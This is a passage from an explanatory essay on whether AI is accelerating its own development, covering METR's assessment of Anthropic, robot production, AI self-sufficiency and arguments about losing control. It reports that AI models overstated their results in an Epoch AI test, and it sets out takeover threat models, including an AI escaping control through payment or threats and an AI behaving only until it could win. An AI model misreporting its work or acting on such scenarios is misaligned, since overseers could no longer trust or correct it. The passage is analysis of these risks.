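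The 95 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Suppose a model can do the 60 easiest of 100 tasks one year, 70 the next year and 90 the year after. Whether the second gain is twice the first depends on how much harder each task is than the one before. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 with different analysis choices, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

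The scores might also reflect a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, did much better than its predecessors, and someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress before and after it was no faster than usual. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule this out, since they raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if progress also became 1.63 times as fast. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump may be temporary if Anthropic used an unusual amount of compute for that model. METR was confident, however, that faster growth in training compute did not cause the overall acceleration.

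Most of METR's team settled on a factor of about two, and said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or another model can grade. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that companies now train their models on this kind of task. Scores could therefore rise much faster than the skills that open-ended research requires.

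### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share. One told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they try far more ideas with AI.

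Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said these details could help other developers speed up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check that either. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable.

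The assessment appeared two weeks before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, so the company may have wanted investors to hear that it was speeding up. But its actions suggest that it wasn't trying to exaggerate its progress. Its own public report in August gave a lower figure than METR's, and the company removed the evidence that would have made METR's figure more convincing.

### What faster coding does for research

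Anthropic has published many figures about its own use of AI. The company's *When AI builds itself* says Anthropic engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May. It also describes a recurring test in which each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times.

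Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated how much eight times as much code would increase research output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on work like reading, planning and meetings, and AI helps only with code. In a standard economic model, their output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa found that this result hardly changes if code and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly. He lowered his estimate to about 2.5 because AI helps less with the most important code.

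The true figure could be lower still, because AI may write longer programs to do the same job and people may ask it for programs they barely need. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, programmers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, adjusting for it reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate to around two.

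Counting lines of code has since become even less informative. By the third quarter, daily code per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). It is hard to believe that research sped up nearly that much in a few months. A more relevant measure is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led under human supervision. A September 2026 post by Anthropic on measuring the pace of AI development estimates that this share rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

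### Cotra's inference

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold, perhaps tenfold. She makes three main assumptions.

**Chip progress did not speed up.** If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, any extra progress has to come from better algorithms. If compute and algorithms each used to contribute half of the progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

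Cotra assumes that research labour and compute for experiments contribute equally to algorithmic progress, which is proportional to the square root of each. Without extra chips, researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast to make algorithmic progress two to three times as fast.

**Ideas keep getting harder to find.** A company that moves at twice its old pace uses up the easy ideas twice as quickly. Hiring used to make up for the growing difficulty, but the human staff is still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. This raises Cotra's estimate to around ten.

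She uses "ten times as fast" to mean that every researcher experiences ten days for each day that passes outside. This is much better than having ten times as many researchers, because they would get in one another's way.

The second assumption makes the most difference. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that gives labour slightly more weight than compute, with an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5. The range of four to nine then becomes 3.5 to 7.4. If labour's exponent is only one third, its share of research spending in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, the range becomes 8 to 27. If labour could not replace experiments at all, even infinitely fast researchers would make no difference. So if METR is right that AI caused most of the speed-up, either research labour can replace at least some experiments, or AI has helped researchers get more out of each one.

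Cotra notes that tenfold fits surprisingly well with what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR considers this very loose evidence, with good reason. In its early-2025 experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls even that very unlikely, if it means that AI helped as much as fitting four hours of work into every hour would.

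The table compares these estimates, which measure different things.

| What became faster or larger at Anthropic | By how much | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer, spring 2026 | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Researchers' output, through help with code alone, spring 2026 | about 2.5 times | Kwa |
| Staff's own work in their opinion, October 2026 | about 12 times | polls that Brinsa describes |
| Researchers' speed, inferred from the pace of progress, autumn 2026 | about 10 times | Cotra |
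| Progress of the models on well-specified tasks, October 2026 | about 2 times | METR |

Kwa and Cotra disagree less than it seems, because AI improved between the spring and the autumn, and Kwa counted only AI's help with code. But a rise from 2.5 to 10 in a few months would be very steep. It seems more likely that one of the two figures is much too high or too low, or that AI caused less of the doubling than METR thinks.

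### The line in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to its research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

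Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic placed itself below that threshold because AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, a private version of Anthropic's report was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but it also described a speedup above twofold as plausible. In early November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

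In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic's August report that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Using figures from the private version of the report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and it thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In May, METR had similarly accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report but found its evidence inadequate. The February report relied on a staff survey and counted a missing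 answer as a "no".

Cotra goes further and thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The second condition looks easy to meet, because it only requires AI to be a plausible cause. It is less clear whether the first is met. The policy compares progress with the fastest earlier rate, while METR compared it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was relatively slow for Anthropic. If the fastest sustained rate was 20 percent above that average, METR's figure of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. The policy also concerns capabilities in general, while METR measured well-specified tasks. But the company only has to expect a doubling, so Cotra's reading is reasonable, though nobody can prove it from the public evidence.

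The policy's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, marks a speed that worries Anthropic and raises the question of whether the pace will keep rising. It is not necessarily the point at which acceleration becomes self-sustaining. A company could double its pace and stay there for years, or feedback could become strong enough to sustain itself before progress had doubled.

### A loop that may be too weak

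The technology writer Ramez Naam agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself, but he doubts that this feedback loop will become self-sustaining. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for that to happen. He still expects AI to progress very fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

If a self-sustaining loop needs each improvement to lead to another of the same size, Naam's estimate means that each one now leads to another only a tenth to a fifth as large. The formula for a nuclear pile below the critical point, 1 ÷ (1 − k), gives a rough idea of the effect, where k is the size of each improvement relative to the one before it. With k between 0.1 and 0.2, AI would add only 11 to 25 percent to the progress that people and chips produce by themselves. The 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in METR's figures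 would need a k of about 0.4, less than half the critical value of 1. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9 percent per point, compared with the 15 percent required, corresponds to a k of 0.6.

These comparisons are crude, because k may change and a temporary burst can exceed what the formula allows. Still, they suggest that METR's result is evidence against Naam's number but not against his conclusion, because a loop could be several times stronger than he thinks and still be too weak to sustain itself.

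Naam published his estimate in September, before METR's assessment, and based it partly on the absence of any sign that progress was accelerating. That part of his case now looks weaker, but his other arguments don't depend on it. He thinks impressive gains on AI's own measures bring sharply diminishing returns in real work, that progress becomes harder as the easy ideas run out, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace. He also says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the field needs better data.

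The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas raise a related concern, that each unit of progress costs more than the last. If each additional ECI point takes about 15 percent more compute, gaining 14 points takes about seven times as much, unless better algorithms supply part of the gain. A company's scores could therefore rise at a steady rate while its costs rose severalfold every year, and the scores alone would not show the added spending.

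So far, the leading AI companies' revenue has grown fast enough to pay for much of this. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that their revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

### Google's result, and AI working alone

Google DeepMind, another leading company, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment.

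The comparison with Anthropic suggests that having AI write most of the code is not enough to speed up progress as a whole. Anthropic may use AI better or have a larger backlog of ideas to program. The two companies' indexes may also measure different things.

Google DeepMind's position then seemed to change. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as the News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI is developing fast enough that the situation could have changed within a month or two. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a report with measurements, and executives have reasons to sound optimistic. Until the company publishes newer figures, the October report remains the better guide.

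Experiments in which AI works without people help explain why a speed-up might be limited. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could invent one.

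Salvaggio describes another study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues. They gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to judge the results. The agents handled all the engineering, but the judges rejected their work on both questions. The agents were bad at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and noticing when an approach had failed and they should start again.

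These results don't necessarily conflict with METR's findings, because an AI that fails as an independent researcher can still make its human colleagues much faster, for example by quickly programming their ideas. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Both studies tested models that were no longer the best available by November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly in public models and becoming harder to measure.

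### The public index

Outsiders can look for an acceleration in Epoch AI's public index. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI also found that progress had nearly doubled in speed in 2024, and linked this to reasoning models and to more training by trial and error on scored tasks.

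AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused that acceleration, so they may not have caused Anthropic's either. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the 2024 speed-up was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's public scores did not begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have gained from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

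Public scores up to summer 2026 fit this explanation well. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), then by about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). OpenAI's best score rose by about 14 points a year between December 2024 and April 2026 and did not accelerate a second time.

The autumn's results fit it less well. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, beating the record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the record had risen by 14 points a year from Fable 5's score of 162.5, it would have been about 168, so Fable 5.2 arrived roughly five months early. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled it a week later, which meant that OpenAI's best score had risen at more than 20 points a year since April. That looks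 like the second acceleration that Anthropic's late adoption of reasoning training would not explain.

Two or three models are not much evidence, and the margin of error for a single score is about three points either way. A five-month lead is also far smaller than the discontinuities AI Impacts looked for in other technologies. But if the next few models stay above the old line, it will be hard to argue that only Anthropic sped up.

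### A one-off gain or a continuing one

A year of faster progress could lead to several different futures. One of METR's readers estimates that Anthropic's internal index has recently risen by 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. The later figures in this table are invented.

| Points gained in | A single jump | A lasting change of pace | A continuing acceleration |
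|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Second year | 15 | 29 | 41 |
| Third year | 15 | 29 | 57 |

All the public evidence about Anthropic comes from the first row, where the three cases are the same. Cotra's warning that superintelligence could arrive within a year is a simple extrapolation that assumes the last column. She calls the extrapolation naive, but considers it reasonable to expect better AI to speed up researchers more and more.

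Even the last column would not show that the acceleration sustains itself, because AI companies are still adding chips quickly. Kwa estimates that compute triples every year and that this alone increases research resources about 1.6-fold. If the supply of chips also began to grow faster, progress could keep accelerating even with a fairly weak feedback loop. Researchers would have to subtract the contribution of new chips and staff and see whether the pace still rose. METR has seen some of the data needed for this, but Anthropic has kept its estimates of algorithmic progress private.

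The kind of work AI does matters as much as the size of the gain. If it mostly programs experiments that people had already thought of, it will eventually work through the backlog, and progress will again depend on how quickly people have good ideas. The gain would happen only once, though it might be large and take years. If AI also begins to supply the ideas, and each new model supplies better ones, the gain can repeat. Claude's rise from leading less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research to leading 26 percent points in that direction, but the 15 and 2 percent in Epoch AI's test suggest that the models of mid-2026 still had a long way to go.

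## Could an AI build its own technology without people?

Even if AI supplied the ideas in AI research as well as the code, it would still depend on an enormous number of people. Crews keep power stations running, technicians replace failed parts in data centres, and skilled staff run the factories that make the chips. AI would still need these people even if it could improve its own software. If they all stopped work, even the most capable model would run only until the power failed or the hardware wore out.

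Cotra defines technological self-sufficiency as the point at which a population of AI systems, together with the machines it runs, could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain its power supply and buildings, mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and make the wafers into chips. Over time it would also need new science to replace materials that ran out and to survive rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

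This threshold depends on equipment as well as ability. An AI able to operate every machine in the supply chain would still need people if they still did those jobs and nobody had built robots to replace them. An AI might also escape human control long before it was self-sufficient, for instance by paying or threatening people to keep it running.

Self-sufficiency is different from self-improvement. An AI that copied itself and its factories for a century without becoming any smarter would be self-sufficient. An AI that redesigned itself every week but relied on people to staff its data centre would not be. The economists Trammell and Korinek make a similar distinction between machines that replicate themselves by doing all the work of production and machines that improve themselves by doing the research. They conclude that automating production would be enough to greatly raise economic growth,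 while automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone.

### Von Neumann's critical size

In lectures in 1949, John von Neumann described a threshold for machines that build other machines. The lectures were published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another needs a full description of it as well as instructions for the work. This suggests that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. Yet living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and their distant descendants can be far more complicated.

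Von Neumann argued that a machine needs some minimum number of parts to build machines at least as complex as itself. With fewer parts, it can build only simpler machines, a process he called "degenerative". Above the minimum, the process can become "explosive".

He supported this with a design. A machine floats among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches and artificial muscles, and carries a tape that describes what to build. It has three units:

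- **A** reads a tape and builds whatever machine the tape describes.
- **B** copies any tape.
- **C** tells B to copy the tape and A to build the machine, then attaches the spare tape to the new machine and releases it.

If the tape describes A, B and C, the machine builds a second complete machine with its own tape. It uses the tape once as instructions and once as something to copy, so the description never has to contain a description of itself. Von Neumann could also add a device, D, to the description. A parent without D would then build a more complicated child that had one. A random error in the part of the tape that describes D would pass to later generations, like a mutation.

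The design shows that a machine can, in principle, reproduce itself and build something more complicated. Von Neumann guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, but he had no good estimate and admitted that he could not yet define or measure complexity. He also left open whether machines would steadily improve this way. No part of his machine invents anything, so the plan for D has to come from outside the machine or from a lucky accident.

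He also made the machine's task easier by giving it ready-made parts. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, points out that the design doesn't account for fuel and has no means of repairing damage. The only version he worked out in detail exists on an imaginary grid, where one machine and its tape take up about 200,000 squares. Nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

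Today's AI has an equivalent of B in von Neumann's design, because copying a model's parameters to another computer is easy. Von Neumann left out a source of new designs, and AI could become one. But AI has no equivalent of A, which would be the worldwide industry that produces chips, electricity and machinery. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee, 2026), a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that sustaining the present AI population takes tens of millions of people.

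### Three loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's work on types of intelligence explosion separates three feedback loops, which would replace different groups of these people.

| Loop | What AI would do | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Find better algorithms and training data | Design and make chips, run data centres and power stations |
| Chip technology | Also design better chips and the machines that make them | Build and run the factories, mines and power stations |
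| Chip production | Also build and run factories with robots | Nothing, if the robots also handle mining, energy and repairs |

A fixed stock of chips limits the software loop, physics eventually limits the chip-design loop, and the supply of energy and materials limits the chip-production loop. Davidson and his co-authors expect the chip loops to build up more gradually than the software loop, towards a theoretical maximum of about one doubling of effective compute a day.

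Neither of the first two rows amounts to self-sufficiency, however strong the feedback, but a strong software loop could produce the AI that completes the third. Cotra's forecast relies on this, since she expects AI to become much more intelligent while companies are automating the physical work. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

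### How fast factories could copy themselves

Von Neumann also worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could grow by reinvesting its own output. Suppose each tonne of machinery supplies its own steel and electricity, produces 1.2 tonnes of new machinery a year, and loses 0.2 tonnes to wear. If all the new machinery is put to work, the stock doubles every year.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, applied this method to U.S. government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He found that if robots did all the work, the economy could double its physical output roughly every year using 2017 production methods. Each doubling would still take well under two years with construction delays included. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it produces, and because there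 are no workers to staff extra factories.

Robots would also pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would save its price in wages in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

Binder assumes that AI can already do all the cognitive work people do, which he says current systems are not close to doing. Even then, the first stage would be slow, because the world has few autonomous robots and few tools for making more. He expects overall production to take several years to double, and electricity generation about four. Even doubling every year would be far slower than doubling every day. To come near Davidson and his co-authors' maximum, AI would need enormous gains from software or entirely new ways of making things.

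Some jobs may resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This is a good argument that growth could continue, but it doesn't show that the economy could run without people. An economy of any size would stop without them if it still needed them for one task in 20.

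### Robots in 2026

The world already makes tens of millions of robots a year, but most are vacuum cleaners and drones, according to Denain and Rivière's estimates for Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026).

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years |
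| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, and would reach 16 million a year in 2030 if that continued. But most buyers want them for research or marketing, because few of the robots can do much useful work. Denain and Rivière consider the trend too unusual to rely on.

They also found that precision gears, which let a small motor move a heavy limb, would limit robot production more than any other part. A humanoid needs about six gears of one common type. The world makes three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry bought any. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

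Denain and Rivière think that if demand soared at the end of 2027 because robots had become able to do most manual work, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These estimates assume that people run the factories. Robots could speed up production by helping to build more robots, but only after the first few waves.

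A sudden leap in AI ability would therefore not produce a robot workforce overnight. But the delay would last only years, and it would be shorter if companies had already built millions of robots for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Hands, repairs and know-how

Lee thinks Cotra's forecast is much too early. He puts the chance of a self-sufficient AI population within 20 years at less than 10 percent, and his median estimate is 50 years. Six years ago he visited a company whose delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels, seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from universal.

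Self-driving cars have followed a similar course. Lee says that Waymo's software handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, but that it was very hard to predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix. He thinks the technology basically works now, but that Waymo will still need years to build enough cars and get regulators' approval before most taxis are driverless.

Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra suspects that poor control matters more than poor bodies. Binder agrees, noting that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled work when controlled competently. Lee doubts that current robots have good enough hands, and worries even more about durability. A human body can work for decades and heals from minor injuries, but a robot that needs factory repairs every week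 is no use to most employers.

Lee's objection about durability is strong as long as robots have to compete with human workers, but it would matter less to an AI population that had no human workers. Lee himself says that if a society needed only a thousand robot bodies, AI could keep repairing and replacing them. In a whole economy, though, frequent repairs would take up a large part of the robots' output.

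Know-how may be an even harder problem. Lee imagines that everyone in the world's chip industry disappears but leaves behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things that no one has written down, such as which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do these jobs if doing so is profitable, and that AI may become good enough at learning to work out the rest by trial and error. Lee questions whether it would be profitable, since saving on wages would not necessarily make a factory produce more. Cotra answers that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply, and that automation could help TSMC expand.

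The incentive looks strong in chip factories, and AI that worked beside the staff for years could learn much of what they know before anyone left. It is weaker for the thousands of suppliers further up the chain. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, pointed out that someone also has to mine the ores and arrange transport. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such jobs at around the same time, much as language models learned to write essays and code together. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, which could remain cheapest for a long time.

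AI could therefore come to need far fewer people before it needs none. Cotra and Lee discussed a halfway stage in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. Cotra finds it plausible that such an economy would need only thousands of people alongside millions of robots. Lee doubts it because the remaining jobs, such as those at a mine in Chile, would be scattered around the world and need people on site.

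### A shorter route

Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence could build its own technology without copying human industry, by using biology, or nanotechnology on a similar scale, to make microscopic machines that build copies of themselves and then larger things. Bacteria already make their own parts from common elements without mines or chip factories, so physics allows something of the kind. Cotra also takes this route seriously and imagines AI eventually running inside bacteria-like machines that can replicate within hours. With enough energy and material, a machine that copied itself every three hours would have more than 16 million descendants after three days.

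However, evolution needed an enormous amount of trial and error to produce bacteria, and bacteria don't run AI models. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a more controllable technology, atomically precise manufacturing, and scientists have argued about it for decades. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* lists the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley, the physicist Richard Jones and the Royal Society among the proposal's critics. Drexler replies that they have misunderstood him and that he isn't proposing a "universal assembler" that could make any possible object. Researchers who tried to build diamond-like structures atom by atom struggled for years, and their work gradually stopped.

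Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* argues that new products always require repeated physical trials, and that no amount of intelligence could replace them with simulation. Accurate simulation does take a lot of computing. In some of the best standard methods of quantum chemistry, the computing required grows with the seventh power of a molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as much. A superintelligence might find a better method, but it would still have to learn how its designs behaved.

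Simulation can sometimes be enough, because a designer often doesn't need an exact one. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most proteins without calculating the motion of every atom. But it learned to do so from a large collection of shapes that laboratories had measured over decades. AI may find equally good shortcuts where such data exist, but may otherwise have to run the experiments itself.

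Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments more easily than the time each one takes. Suppose people would need 200 rounds of tests to perfect a new material, with each round lasting a week and depending on the one before. The work would take them almost four years. An AI that learned ten times as much from each round would still need 20 weeks. This favours biology over heavy industry as a shortcut, because many microbes grow overnight, while a chip factory takes years to build.

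Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to replace people, though he thinks it might take decades. Cotra does not think anyone can be confident that a fast biological or nanotechnological route is very unlikely. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* suggests making such disputes more concrete by naming one technology, specifying the AI workers and equipment available, and estimating how long they would need to develop it. For a microscopic machine that copies itself, the answer would depend heavily on how many more rounds of experiments it would take to get from today's biology to a working design, which nobody can estimate well.

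## Whether control would be lost at one point or gradually

People might lose control in a single failed attempt to stop one system, or over years in which they handed more and more decisions to AI. The loss could be sudden even if AI improved slowly and evenly, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there would still be one decisive moment in that case. An AI could be beyond people's control while it still needed them to run its mines and data centres, as long as it could count on them to keep working.

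### One critical try

Their argument concerns alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals its developers intend. Their book separates the time before AI could defeat humanity from the time after. Steven Adler, in his review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the passage. Before, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. The argument has five steps:

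1. With present methods, an AI may end up with goals that its developers did not want.
2. While that AI is too weak to win a conflict with people, it has good reason to behave, since they could retrain it or switch it off.
3. Once it could win, it no longer has that reason.
4. Developers cannot safely test an AI that could win, because a failed test would kill everyone.
5. Their methods therefore have to work the first time, on an AI in a situation that no earlier AI has faced.

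None of these steps depends on how fast AI improves. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that thresholds "don't matter all that much, in the end" to their conclusion. They need only assume that AIs will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. Max Harms, who defends their book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), points out that the AI in its disaster story cannot improve itself much until after people have lost power. The argument does contain a threshold in the balance of power between AI and people, but a smooth rise in ability could cross it.

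In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to choosing a dictator. To test whether a colleague named Bob could be trusted with a country, someone might first make him mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople could still beat Bob up and refuse him the real job, so his good behaviour would be little evidence of what he would do with an army.

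Developers could try to make the test more realistic by tricking a weak AI into believing it could win. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for the trick differs from the one that matters, and that being told about a weapon differs from building one and understanding it in detail. Researchers might instead learn to read an AI's internal workings and predict what it would do. But their prediction would rest on a theory they had checked only on weaker AIs, whose workings might differ from those of a superintelligence. A plan for several superintelligences to police one another would also have to work the first time.

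The supplement compares such theories to Newton's mechanics, which made excellent predictions for about two centuries but fails near the speed of light. The only hints of a problem were small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit.

### The sharp left turn

Soares also expects a dangerous change in AI itself, the "sharp left turn" for which Pope found no evidence in human evolution. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that AIs will at some point start to work very well far outside their training, including in ways that let them reshape the world, but that their alignment will not carry over.

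An AI's skills could carry over to a new job even if its values do not. In an invented example, a company trains an AI to handle complaints and rewards it when customers give high ratings. The AI could come to care about solving people's problems or about the ratings, and in this job it would behave much the same either way. The company then puts it in charge of a hospital. The AI still plans well, partly because the results of bad plans correct them. If it orders too little blood, for example, the hospital runs out. Nothing corrects a wrong goal as reliably, so an AI that cares about ratings could plan skilfully to turn away patients who are likely to complain.

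A sharp left turn adds a second possibility to the critical-try argument, in which an AI may have hidden bad goals all along. An AI that had never deceived anyone could still become dangerous, because goals that seemed fine in every earlier situation would lead to terrible results in a new one.

Some researchers believe the opposite, that "alignment generalizes farther than capabilities". *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI. In the hospital example, doctors who watched the AI's decisions could correct its goals as well as its plans. The review is still mostly pessimistic.

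Christiano objects in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that no foreseeable way of building AI involves a big leap in intelligence without further training. Developers can keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. The company in the example could train its AI on hospital work before putting it in charge of a hospital. This is a good answer for most new situations, but no developer can safely include a chance to take over the world in training.

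### Does the argument need a sudden break?

Clara Collier reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine *Asterisk* in *More Was Possible* (2025). She argues that the book's claim that humanity gets only one try depends on a sudden takeoff, which she thinks the book barely defends. She thinks the claim assumes that today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence to teach researchers anything about it. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she expects people to get more than one try. In a comment on Harms's reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she withdrew some of her wording about an intelligence explosion but still held that the book's scenario requires "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first artificial general intelligence and earlier systems.

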